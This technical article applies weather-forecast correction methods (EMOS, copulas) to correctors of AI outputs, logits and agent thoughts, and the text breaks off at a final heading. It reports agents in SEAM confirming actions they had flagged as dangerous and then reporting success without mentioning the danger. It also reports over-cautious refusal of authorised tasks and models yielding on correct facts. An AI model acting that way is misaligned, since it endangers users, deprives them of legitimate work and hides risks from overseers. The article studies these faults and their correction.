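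The observation should fall outside the range of a well-calibrated 51-member ensemble in 2 cases out of 52, or about 4% of the time. In *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Mihalina (2026) found that it fell outside the range 30% of the time for European temperature forecasts from 2018.

The standard remedy is *ensemble model output statistics* (EMOS), which Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues introduced in 2005. It replaces the separate members with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

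mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The numbers a and b correspond to the intercept and slope in MOS. The number c adds the same amount of uncertainty every day, while d scales the ensemble's variance. If the fitted d is close to zero, the ensemble's spread was of no use, because days when the members disagreed were no harder to forecast than days when they agreed.

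Least squares can't fit c and d, because it looks only at the error of the central forecast. EMOS instead minimises the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), averaged over past cases:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and y is the observed temperature. The second term is 0 when z is below y and 1 otherwise. At each z, the squared difference is the Brier score for the event "z or lower". Baran and Lakatos (2025) point out in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* that the CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. The CRPS is in degrees, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

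For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution:

CRPS = σ [w(2Φ(w) − 1) + 2φ(w) − 1/√π], where w = (y − μ)/σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Take an ensemble with a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 1, and suppose that past data gave a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 3. The corrected mean is 21 degrees and the corrected variance is 4, so σ is 2. If the observed temperature is 23 degrees, w is 1 and the score is 2 × (0.683 + 0.484 − 0.564) = 1.20. Here is the same calculation for two other forecasts and for a second possible observation:

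| Forecast | CRPS if 23° observed | CRPS if 21° observed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw: mean 20°, standard deviation 1° | 2.44 | 0.60 |
| Mean corrected: 21°, 1° | 1.45 | 0.23 |
| Mean and spread corrected: 21°, 2° | 1.20 | 0.47 |

Widening the distribution improves the score when the observation is far from the forecast and worsens it when the observation is close. The fitting procedure selects the width that gives the best average score over the training period. If a corrector predicted a very wide distribution every day, observations would rarely fall outside its expected range, but it would score badly.

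*Bayesian model averaging*, the other standard method, also dates from 2005. It corrects each member for bias, puts a small bell curve around each one, and adds the curves together, with more weight on members that have done well in the past:

p(y) = Σ wₖ gₖ(y)

Here gₖ is the curve around member k, and wₖ is its weight. The combined curve can have two peaks. If half the members forecast that a cold front will pass by noon and half do not, Bayesian model averaging can show both outcomes, while EMOS with a normal distribution puts the highest probability between them.

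Forecasters also choose between pooled and separate fits when they correct ensembles. Baran and Lakatos applied EMOS to wind forecasts for 8,726 stations in three ways: with one set of coefficients for all stations, one set for each station, and one set for each of 90 groups of similar stations. They fitted the coefficients on 60 days of data. Separate fits did best for the first six days of the forecast, and after that the grouped fits did equally well.

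In the same study, EMOS clearly improved forecasts of whether the wind would exceed 5 metres per second, but it helped less at 10 and less still at 15, a weakness that matters for oversight. Baran and Lakatos suggest that the chosen distribution, a normal curve cut off at zero, gives too little probability to very strong winds. Strong winds are also rare, so they have little effect on an average score.

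### What neural versions add

In 2018, Stephan Rasp and Sebastian Lerch introduced a neural version of EMOS. It keeps the bell curve and the CRPS but replaces the four numbers with a network that outputs the mean and the standard deviation. The network can use far more than the ensemble's mean and variance. One of Baran and Mihalina's networks takes in all 51 members, forecasts of cloud and wind, the station's coordinates, and the height difference between the station and the nearest point on the model's grid.

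A single network for all stations, trained on 2017 data from 122 stations in five European countries, cut the average CRPS on 2018 data from 1.20 to 0.95. That was slightly better than the 0.96 from separate, simpler networks for each station. The single network takes each station's coordinates as input, so it can learn from every station's data and still treat each station differently.

The correction made the forecasts less sharp, meaning that their ranges were wider. The ensemble's range averaged 4.36 degrees and contained the observation 69.6% of the time. The network's matching range averaged 6.61 degrees and contained it 94.4% of the time, close to the 96.2% that a sound forecast should reach. Much of this widening was necessary because the raw range was far too narrow. To test whether all of it was necessary, Baran and Mihalina added a small penalty for wide ranges to the training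 score. The average range fell to 5.96 degrees and the CRPS improved slightly. Across five network designs, the penalty narrowed the range by 8% to 12%.

They describe the accompanying loss of coverage as slight, from 94.4% to 92.2%. But the share of observations that fell outside the range rose from 5.6% to 7.8%, an increase of more than a third. A developer who looked only at the average score would have preferred the version whose range missed more observations.

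Networks are also harder to inspect. Baran and Lakatos call EMOS more transparent and easier to interpret than machine-learning methods. A reader can tell from four coefficients how much the corrector shifts and widens a forecast, whereas a network's correction may change with any of its inputs.

### Keeping corrected quantities consistent

The dew point is the temperature to which air must cool before its moisture starts to condense, so it cannot be higher than the air temperature. Correcting temperature and dew point separately can break this rule. Suppose the model forecasts a temperature of 10 degrees and a dew point of 9. One equation lowers the temperature to 8.5 and another raises the dew point to 9.5. Each change may be right on average, but together they put the dew point above the temperature, which is physically impossible.

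Developers can reduce the problem when they fit the equations. Antolik and Baker's laboratory fits temperature and dew point together and gives both equations the same predictors. Dallavalle explains that using the same predictors also makes the probabilities of clear, scattered, broken and overcast sky add up to exactly 1. However, using the same predictors doesn't stop the predicted dew point from exceeding the predicted temperature.

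The US service therefore checks the corrected forecasts before release. Dallavalle and colleagues report that when the dew point is higher than the temperature, the system sets both to their average, which is 9 degrees in this example. If the forecast maximum is lower than one of the three-hourly temperatures for the same day, the system raises the maximum to match. The equations can also indicate snow on a day with a forecast maximum in the mid-50s Fahrenheit, but the developers left such conflicts for the forecaster to resolve. They added a check only if they were reasonably confident that it would not make the forecasts worse.

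A language model's corrector can create the same kind of conflict. If it separately recalibrates the model's confidence in a claim and in the opposite claim, it may assign 70% to one and 40% to the other, which add up to more than 100%.

For ensembles, correcting each quantity separately does more damage. In the raw ensemble, each member is one complete version of tomorrow's weather, with a temperature and a dew point that belong together. EMOS turns these into two separate distributions and loses the pairing. Forecasters restore it with a *copula*, a description of how the ranks of several quantities go together, whatever their individual distributions. Flos, François and colleagues (2025), in *COBASE*, set out the common procedure:

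1. Choose a reference set of paired values, such as the raw ensemble.
2. Correct each quantity separately with EMOS.
3. Take evenly spaced values from each corrected distribution, one for each member.
4. Reorder these values so that their ranks match those in the reference set.

Suppose the raw ensemble has three members, with temperatures of 11, 13 and 9 degrees and dew points of 8, 10 and 6. The second member is the warmest and most humid, and the third is the coolest and driest. EMOS gives temperatures of 8, 10 and 12 and dew points of 5, 7 and 9. Random pairing could put a temperature of 8 with a dew point of 9, which is physically impossible. Reordering changes only how the corrected values are paired, giving the first member 10 and 7, the second 12 and 9, and the third 8 and 5. The method copies the raw ensemble's ranks and does not enforce physical limits, so if the corrected dew points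 were high enough, one could still exceed the temperature it is paired with.

The main methods differ in where the reference comes from. Ensemble copula coupling uses the raw ensemble, so it relies on the base model to get the links right. The Schaake shuffle uses past observations, and a variant, Sim Schaake, uses observations from days with similar forecasts. Flos and colleagues' method, COBASE, fits a copula to the previous 30 days and draws the reference ranks from it.

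They compared the methods on temperature and dew point at six Dutch stations and on temperature at three groups of Austrian stations. No method was best on every test. On the Dutch data, COBASE had the best energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities, but ensemble copula coupling had the best variogram score, which is more sensitive to errors in the links between those quantities. On the Austrian data, COBASE did best for the mountain peaks and Sim Schaake did best for the other two groups. Sim Schaake and the Schaake shuffle had an advantage in this comparison because both could use about four years of data, including data from after the forecast date that a working weather service would not have.

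## Correcting an AI model's finished answers

A corrector for finished answers works without access to the base model's weights or logits. It replaces the whole text, so the size of its correction is harder to see than that of a MOS equation, which shifts a number.

### How Aligner learns to edit

Ji and colleagues published the corrector Aligner in 2024. It was not the first corrector, but later ones still build on its training method. The models whose answers it corrected are now outdated. The strongest were GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023.

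Each training example consists of a question x, an original answer y₀ and a corrected answer y₁. Ji and colleagues gathered about 27,000 questions and had open models such as Alpaca-7B and Vicuna answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. The annotators wrote about 27% of the corrections. Answers that already met the standard stayed unchanged, so the data also include examples in which y₁ is the same as y₀.

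The corrector, μ, is itself a language model. Training lowers this loss, averaged over the triples:

loss = −log μ(y₁ | y₀, x)

The corrector reads the question and the original answer, and its loss is small when it gives the corrected answer a high probability. For a ten-token correction, the loss is 6.9 if the corrector gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, and 1.05 if it gives each a probability of 0.9. The training is ordinary fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input.

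A short argument shows why training does not need the base model's weights. The base model π could write many different drafts, and the probability that the whole system outputs y₁ is a sum over all of them. That sum is at least as large as the single term for the draft y₀, so:

−log(system's probability of y₁) ≤ −log μ(y₁ | y₀, x) − log π(y₀ | x)

The last term depends only on the frozen base model. Training the corrector lowers the other term, and with it the upper limit on the system's loss.

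In a warm-up stage, the corrector learns to copy the original answer. It then trains on real corrections to learn when to change that answer. Ji and colleagues tried using 2% to 50% of the data for the warm-up. Warming up improved the final corrector, but they found no easy way to choose how much data to use.

The argument for using a small corrector is that editing an answer is easier than writing one. The draft already supplies most of the content, so the corrector has to learn only how a better answer differs from a worse one, and it can leave a good draft unchanged.

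*Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of a 250-million-parameter model trained to correct grammar. One received only the faulty sentence, while the other also received five corrections drafted by PaLM-62B, a model about 250 times larger. On F0.5, a 100-point scale that penalises wrong edits more than missed ones, the first version scored 59.4, the second 62.5 and PaLM-62B alone 59.9. When both versions were trained on only 1,000 examples, the one that received the drafts scored 15 points higher.

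The advantage shrank to half a point when the small model had 11 billion parameters. On news summaries, where PaLM's drafts were poor, the small model did slightly worse with drafts than without them. Drafts therefore seem to help most when the corrector is small, the training data are scarce and the drafts are decent.

### One corrector on eleven base models

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each of them to eleven base models without retraining. GPT-4 and crowdworkers compared the original answers with the corrected ones. The score is:

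(wins − losses) / all comparisons × 100%

A 47% gain in harmlessness could come from 60% wins, 13% losses and 27% draws, so it does not mean 47% less harm. Quality inspectors agreed with the crowdworkers 82% of the time. GPT-4 is a questionable judge because it also wrote some of the training corrections and may rate answers that resemble its own more highly.

These are some of the 7-billion-parameter corrector's scores on two sets of 700 questions designed to draw out harmful answers:

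| Base model | BeaverTails: helpful | BeaverTails: harmless | HarmfulQA: helpful | HarmfulQA: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude 2 | 58.4% | 30.3% | 69.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 51.0% | 55.9% | −1.0% | 33.6% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.2% | 2.4% | −6.6% | 4.1% |

Individual table cells are a better guide than the paper's overall averages. The average helpfulness gain is 68.9% in the abstract but 21.9% in the main text because the two figures come from different test sets.

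The corrector was trained partly on answers from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training. Llama2-70B-Chat, by contrast, had extensive safety training. According to Ji and colleagues, its answers were already safer on average than the corrections in the training data, so the corrector could do little to improve them. On HarmfulQA, Llama2-70B-Chat's corrected answers lost about 46 more helpfulness comparisons than they won.

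Claude 2's large gains need a different explanation, since the corrector had not trained on that model's answers. Claude 2's original answers were very short, and correction more than tripled their average length, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for longer answers.

The corrector's effect did not vary predictably with its size. On HarmfulQA, the 2-billion-parameter corrector raised Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 21.3%, the 7-billion one lowered it by 6.6%, and the 13-billion one raised it by 6.3%.

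Vernikos and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they moved their grammar corrector to other sizes of PaLM without retraining it:

| Base model | Raw F0.5 | Corrected F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-8B | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| PaLM-62B (used in training) | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 65.4 | 65.2 |

The raw scores differ by almost 17 points and the corrected ones by about 3. The corrector moved every base model's score towards its own, raising the weakest model's score a lot and lowering the strongest's slightly. When the corrector read one draft instead of five, PaLM-540B's score fell further, to 63.6. Upgrading the base model can therefore cause a corrector that used to improve answers to make them worse.

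### Correcting sentence by sentence

Aligner corrects an answer only after the base model has finished it, and by then the model may have built several paragraphs on an early mistake. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects one sentence at a time. The base model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the base model continues from the corrected text. The base model must be able to continue a partly written answer, but the method still needs no access to its weights or logits.

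This suits mathematics, where an error in one step carries into the rest. On 700 problems, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct by 11.3 percentage points and that of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5. With Llama3-70B-Instruct, a sentence-level corrector of 2 billion parameters did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner. The base model still does most of the reasoning, and the corrector only has to redirect it when it makes a mistake.

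The safety results are much less steady. Lou and colleagues applied a 2-billion-parameter corrector to Llama2-70B-Chat and varied the number of correction rounds from 0 to 10. GPT-4 judged the answers using the same wins-minus-losses score. The harmlessness score was negative at six of the first seven settings, with a low of −32.7%. It was positive at all the later settings, but by then helpfulness was dropping from a peak of 76.1% to 9.9% as the answers became too wordy.

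The paper's headline gains, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, both come from round 7, the best setting for harmlessness. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings in harmlessness between rounds to unstable evaluation, which would make the 36.0% unreliable too. If the swings are real, a small change in the number of rounds can make the system more harmful than the base model alone.

### Correcting factual errors

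The critic in *FactCorrector* splits an answer into single claims and runs a web search for each. A language model then judges whether each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim. The system combines these judgments into a probability that each claim is true. A second model receives the claims with a probability below 50%, along with the evidence on them, and rewrites the answer. It also removes claims that the search could neither support nor refute. The cycle repeats until the answer is accurate enough or stops improving.

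Correction raised the share of supported claims in a set of explanatory answers, half of them deliberately wrong, from 70% to 93% with Mixtral-8x22B as the language model and from 62% to 84% with gpt-oss-120b. However, the fact-checker that guided the corrections also scored them, so the scores could not reveal its mistakes.

The results were less encouraging in a small human study of 30 answers, where the corrector fixed 67.4% of the false claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers contained an average of 2.3 false and 4.4 correct claims, so the corrector fixed about 1.6 false claims per answer and lost about 1.2 correct ones. Losing a correct claim may be less serious than stating a false one, but a user who needed that claim is still worse off.

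Answers that are already accurate are a harder test, because a corrector has little to improve and can easily introduce errors. *FactCorrector* compares correction methods on history answers in which typically more than 89% of the claims had support. With two of the four language models, all four rival methods made the answers less accurate. The worst result came from asking gpt-oss-120b to correct answers from its own knowledge, which cut the share of supported claims by roughly 40%. *FactCorrector*'s own method did not make the answers less accurate on average, but it barely improved them.

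### When the model acts before it answers

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the current situation, writes a short passage of reasoning called a thought, takes an action such as clicking a button or running a command, and then reads the result. By the time it writes a final answer, it may have already sent an email or deleted files. Correcting the answer can change how the agent describes those actions, but can't undo them.

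The corrector therefore has to work on an earlier piece of text. *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) places it between the agent's thought and its action. The corrector reads the screenshot, the history and the current thought, rewrites the thought if it looks unsafe, and returns it to the unchanged agent, which chooses an action. For example, if the agent plans to change a file's permissions blindly, the corrector rewrites the thought as a plan to check the file first.

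Zhang and colleagues trained the corrector in a text simulation that tracks every file and window, because collecting real examples of agents damaging computers would be slow and dangerous. On real graphical interfaces, the corrector cut the unsafe rate of UI-TARS, an agent from ByteDance, from 66.5% to 13.0%. A rival system that checks and blocks actions lowered the rate only to 53.9%. Across their tests, the corrector caused false refusals in 5.13% of cases, compared with 22.2% for conventional monitoring.

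In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on much stronger agents. They built four versions of each task: openly harmful, harmful but routine-looking, ordinary, and authorised but risky-looking. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking harmful tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised risky-looking ones. Its main fault was being too cautious, which a blocking layer cannot fix.

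With a 14-billion-parameter corrector editing its thoughts, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the authorised tasks that looked risky and blocked 99.5% of the harmful tasks that looked routine. Across ten combinations of models and agent software, the corrector raised the completion rate by an average of 18.2 percentage points and the blocking rate by 5.4. These are the best results so far for a small corrector on strong models.

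However, GPT-5.5's safety score over all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. In a set of 4,000 tasks, that means about 180 unsafe runs instead of about 24. None of the additional unsafe runs came from the routine-looking harmful tasks, so a builder who watched only the two main scores would have missed them.

The corrector's training mattered a great deal. When Yang and colleagues inserted the same small model without training it for this job, the share of routine-looking harmful tasks that GPT-5.5 blocked fell from 99.5% to 87.6%, so a weak corrector led a strong and cautious agent to take unsafe actions.

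Editing an agent's thoughts works only if the agent writes them down and acts on them. *SEAM* (2026) examined agents that confirm harmful actions on a computer screen. In one case, the agent noted that a booking was for an MRI scan, which is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, and confirmed it anyway. Explicit warnings like this appeared in roughly 50% to 87% of the harmful runs, depending on the model. The agents then reported success without mentioning the danger to the user, so a corrector that read only the final message would have found nothing to correct.

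A rewritten thought that plainly rules out the action might stop some of these agents. But Yang and colleagues' corrector does not see the details of the action, so it cannot check that the action matches the thought. One model in *SEAM*, run with its thinking switched off, wrote nothing before deciding. The overseer needs to check such an agent's actions directly.

### Choosing size, delay and how often to copy

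A larger corrector helps mainly when it has to reason. On a reasoning test about dialogues, Ji and colleagues' smallest corrector produced an average gain of 36.4%, and their largest produced 59.8%. On HarmfulQA, however, the gain in helpfulness was 18.8% with the smallest and 17.9% with the largest. Size matters less when correction is done at the sentence level. Correcting Llama3-70B-Instruct's mathematics answers, Lou and colleagues gained 3.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter corrector and 3.6 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

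A corrector can also be good enough at a task to make the base model unnecessary. Vernikos and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model corrected grammar better on its own than PaLM-62B did, so a builder with that model could have dropped PaLM.

The base model can also criticise and revise its own answers. For GPT-4, this gave a larger gain in helpfulness than Aligner did (26.6% against 17.5%) but a smaller one in harmlessness (15.3% against 26.9%). Self-revision is a poor choice for an overseer who doubts the base model's intentions, because the model would be checking itself.

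The delay a corrector adds depends on how much text it must wait for and how many steps it takes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) timed three correctors on batches of 16 answers. A 2-billion-parameter corrector took about 11 to 14 seconds per batch, and two 7-billion-parameter correctors took about 19 to 23 seconds. The user waits this long on top of the time the base model takes to write.

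Correcting an answer one sentence at a time shortens the wait for the first token. Lou and colleagues report that this wait is ten times as long with Aligner. But the corrector cannot withdraw a sentence the user has already read, even if a later one exposes a mistake in it.

Fact-checking is the slowest because it can require a model call for every pairing of a claim with a passage, or 140 calls for seven claims and 20 passages. A model trained on *FactCorrector*'s corrections needs only one call, but it improved accuracy about half as much with Mixtral and less than a quarter as much with gpt-oss-120b.

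**Copying** is where existing correctors differ most. Azmat and colleagues gave three of them a set of answers that people had labelled harmful or harmless. Two of the correctors output only text, so the researchers counted an answer as copied if the output was similar enough to the input. The third states whether the answer is harmful before it rewrites anything. Their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply these rates:

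| Corrector | Parameters | Harmful answers changed or flagged | Harmless answers changed or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ethical-aligner | 7 billion | 99% | 99% |
| w2s-aligner | 7 billion | 90% | 22% |
| granite-aligner | 2 billion | 78% | 2% |

The first corrector rewrites almost everything. To choose between the other two, a builder needs to know how common harmful answers are. If 100 out of 10,000 answers are harmful, w2s-aligner changes 90 of them and about 2,200 harmless ones, while granite-aligner catches 78 and changes about 160 harmless ones. An explicit verdict also lets the overseer count the interventions and review a sample of them, without inferring from the wording whether the corrector intervened.

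Rewriting an answer unnecessarily risks damaging it. *FactCorrector* includes a test on 100 true claims for which the available evidence conflicted. The right response was to leave every claim alone, but even the best systems changed the meaning of 13.

A builder who has the corrector's weights can also adjust how much it edits. Ji and colleagues found a direction in Aligner's hidden activations that controls the amount of editing. Adding it made the corrector rewrite more, and subtracting it made the corrector copy more, with the amount of editing changing nearly linearly. This adjustment does not make the corrector better at telling good answers from bad ones, so reducing the editing leaves more good answers intact but also leaves more faulty ones uncorrected.

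## Correcting an AI model's word choices as it writes

A corrector can also act earlier, on the logits, which are the scores the system uses to pick each token. This needs access that most commercial models do not offer, but the correction is easy to measure because it changes each score by a known amount, much as a MOS equation changes a forecast temperature.

### Dividing the logits by one number

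The simplest logit correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the model converts the logits into probabilities:

probability = e^(logit/T) / (sum of e^(logit/T) over all tokens)

Developers fit T on held-out examples, choosing the value that minimises the average −log(probability of the right answer). A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them.

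Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and has only three possible next tokens: Sydney with a logit of 2, Canberra with 1 and Melbourne with 0. Uncorrected, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing the logits by a temperature T of 2 changes these to 51%, 31% and 19%. Sydney becomes less likely but still comes first. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third, but no value of T puts Canberra ahead. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves the general case. Scaling raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power 1/T, so a ratio above 1 stays above 1. A system that always picks the top token therefore writes the same text at every temperature.

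In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six open models whether to flag each of about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless texts, which no temperature could change. Its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones, a difference that a single temperature cannot correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists this as a general limit of the method and adds that the temperature needs refitting when the mix of inputs changes.

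Changing a single logit can change the ranking. Villuri and colleagues did this by subtracting a constant from a model's YES logit. Similarly, adding more than 1 to Canberra's logit puts it first. But a fixed addition would favour Canberra in every sentence, so a corrector for general text has to use the context to determine which tokens to raise and by how much.

### Weighing reward against distance

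If each token has a known reward, the best correction has the form given earlier, with β in place of λ:

corrected probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β)

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, start from a standard goal: get the highest average reward while keeping the KL divergence from the base model below a limit. Replacing the limit with a price turns the goal into a single quantity to maximise:

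average reward − β × KL divergence

β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of distance. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one token to another cannot raise the total. This requires reward − β log(corrected/base) to be the same for every token, and rearranging gives the formula. The "∝" sign means that the right-hand side is divided by its sum over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

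Here is the formula applied to the Australian example, with a reward of 1 for Canberra and 0 for the other two:

| Correction | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0 |
| Temperature of 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 0.07 |
| Reward, β = 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.12 |
| Reward, β = 0.5 | 26% | 71% | 4% | 0.47 |

Halving β raises the probability of "Canberra" from 47% to 71% but roughly quadruples the distance. The formula adds reward/β to each logit.

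Finding a reward for each token is difficult because people can judge a finished answer, but the quality of a token in the middle of a sentence depends on what may follow it. Ding and colleagues therefore define the value of an unfinished answer as the reward to expect if the rest is written as well as possible. Computing this value exactly would mean considering every continuation, so a practical corrector has to estimate it.

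### A trained module on a frozen model

Kishore's 34-million-parameter module learns its adjustments from examples of right and wrong answers. At each token, it computes:

corrected logits = base logits + g × U·GELU(D·h)

Here h is the list of activations from the last layer of the frozen Gemma 4 E2B. The matrix D reduces this list from 1,536 numbers to 128. GELU, a standard function that passes on large positive numbers and suppresses negative ones, makes the module non-linear. The matrix U, which holds almost all of the module's weights, expands the result into one adjustment for every possible token. The gate g is a single learned number that starts near zero, so the system initially behaves almost exactly like the base model.

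The training data are 83,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, built from 17,810 different prompts. In the first stage, the module learns to give the right answers a high probability, with a penalty for straying from the base model:

loss = error on the right answers + 0.1 × KL(base ‖ corrected)

The second stage is preference training, which raises the probability of the right answer relative to the base model's own wrong one.

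This penalty measures distance in the opposite direction to the formula above. It averages over the base model's probabilities, so it is largest when the module gives a very low probability to a token that the base model favours. Kishore computes it only on the answers in the training data, so it does not directly keep the module close to the base model's behaviour on other subjects.

| Test | Base model | With the module | With LoRA |
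|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, 60 questions | 7 right | 32 right | 50 right |
| Reworded exam, 120 questions | not measured | 52 right | 93 right |
| MMLU, 200 questions | 62.5% | 62.5% | 32.0% |
| BoolQ, 200 yes-or-no questions | 72.0% | 72.0% | 55.0% |

With the correction module, the system answered 32 of 60 exam questions correctly, or 53.3%. In the abstract, Kishore incorrectly describes this figure as the share of the base model's errors that the module corrected. The base model got 53 questions wrong, and the module produced a net reduction of 25 errors, or 47%. LoRA produced a net reduction of 43 errors, or 81%.

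The original exam's questions were all in the training data, and the reworded exam mostly just adds phrases such as "Can you answer:" to them, so neither exam tests the module on unfamiliar questions. Even that small change lowered the module's score from 53.3% to 43.3%, which suggests that it had partly memorised the wording.

The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the module has about five times as many trainable parameters and LoRA trained for more steps. Kishore describes the distance penalty only for the module, so a LoRA version with the same penalty might have lost less general ability.

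Kishore also calls the penalty critical, because exam accuracy fell to 35.0% when the penalty's weight dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. But the same run doubled the module's inner width from 128 to 256 and quadrupled the preference training, and Kishore acknowledges that any of the three changes could be responsible. MMLU stayed at 62.5% in both runs, so there is no evidence that the penalty protected general ability.

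The unchanged MMLU and BoolQ scores are still the study's most useful result. They show that a module can learn many specific answers without any visible loss on two unrelated tests. But both tests only require choosing among a few options, so the scores are weak evidence about long answers.

### Reusing the model's own output layer

Kishore's module needs a large matrix because it learns from scratch how to turn activations into logits, which the base model's output layer already does. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves that layer frozen and changes its input. It targets three faults: refusing harmless requests, calling tools unnecessarily, and giving in when a user disputes a correct fact.

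1. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the fault and one without.
2. Run the frozen model over both answers and subtract the last-layer activations of the good one from those of the bad one.
3. Find the few directions, eight at most, along which these differences vary most.
4. When the model starts a new answer, measure how far its activations extend along each direction and subtract α times that amount.
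5. Pass the result through the frozen output layer.

The change in the logits is:

change = −α (W V)(Vᵀh)

W is the output layer's matrix, the columns of V are the directions, and h is the list of activations. An α of 1 removes the component along each direction, and a larger α reverses it.

Suppose there is only one direction, and a step along it raises the logit of a token that opens a tool call by 2 and lowers the logit of "The" by 1. If a prompt's activations extend 3 steps along it and α is 0.5, the edit lowers the tool-call logit by 3 and raises the logit of "The" by 1.5. If another prompt's activations extend 1 step in the opposite direction, the same edit raises the tool-call logit by 1. The correction therefore varies by prompt even though V and α are fixed, and nobody has to list the tokens to promote or suppress.

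He and colleagues chose the number of directions and α separately for each model and fault on a development set. Accuracy on the test set rose in all nine cases:

| Base model | Tool use | Refusals | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% → 66.1% | 60.6% → 71.6% | 37.8% → 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 52.0% → 54.9% | 65.7% → 70.3% | 25.3% → 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2% → 67.0% | 85.1% → 86.9% | 42.7% → 49.4% |

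The edit for tool use reduced Qwen's unnecessary tool calls from 97.8% to 52.9%, but it also reduced the share of necessary calls that Qwen made from 99.7% to 80.9%. That could be a bad trade-off for an agent that relies on a tool to check facts. The edit for refusals, by contrast, did not change the share of unsafe requests that any of the three models refused.

The edit seems to work by using information that the output layer does not use. On the tool-use task, a probe on Qwen's activations predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUC of 0.939, although the model called one almost every time. A second probe used only the eight numbers available to the edit. The edit repaired 56.8% of the model's errors where both probes were right, compared with 16.0% where both were wrong. Random directions gave almost no improvement, even with logit changes of the same size.

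LoRA retraining on the same pairs reached higher accuracy in four of the nine cases, including all three for disputed facts, and HeadEdit did better in the other five. On Llama, LoRA raised the share of unsafe requests that the model complied with from 31.8% to 58.5%. HeadEdit also had a side effect, as the edit for disputed facts lowered Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 5.2 points. HeadEdit needs little data and almost no computing time. For refusals on Qwen, 50 pairs improved on the raw model, and results became steadier with 400 to 550 pairs.

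### Correcting AI judges towards human ratings

Developers often use a language model as a judge to rate other models' answers, as Ji and colleagues did with GPT-4. People disagree about such ratings. If half of people give an answer 3 out of 5 and half give it 5, a judge that gives 4 a 99% probability matches the average but leaves at most 1% for the ratings people chose. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) correct frozen judges so that their probabilities match the spread of human ratings.

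The corrector works at a single layer inside the judge. It reads that layer's activations and the judge's raw rating logits, and computes a weight for each of a few learned directions, usually eight. It adds the weighted directions to the activations, and the remaining frozen layers turn the result into new rating probabilities. For ordered ratings, training minimises the ranked probability score, the CRPS adapted to a short list of categories.

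Lyu and colleagues measure the gap between the judge's ratings and people's with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. Across 14 benchmarks, the distance averaged 0.565 for the uncorrected judge, Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.476 after temperature scaling. Dirichlet calibration, which recombines the probabilities of all the ratings with fitted weights and can therefore change their order, lowered it to 0.377. The new corrector lowered it to 0.352, and LoRA retraining lowered it to 0.338.

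A corrector that read only the judge's output probabilities achieved 88% of the new corrector's improvement. Better changes at the layer could have improved the result further. When the researchers used the human ratings of each test item to work out the ideal change at that layer, the distance fell to 0.179. The corrector could not predict the ideal changes well enough from what it read.

Its advantage also disappeared on unfamiliar material. These are average scores on seven benchmarks that use five-point ratings, where lower is better:

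| Method | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 |
| LoRA | 0.450 | 0.786 |

Both methods that use the model's internals did better than Dirichlet calibration on familiar material and worse on unfamiliar material. Lyu and colleagues call the transfer experiments preliminary and warn that their corrector can make accurate ratings worse. An overseer who cannot predict what a judge will have to rate may be better off with Dirichlet calibration, which is simpler.

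### Guiding a large model with small ones

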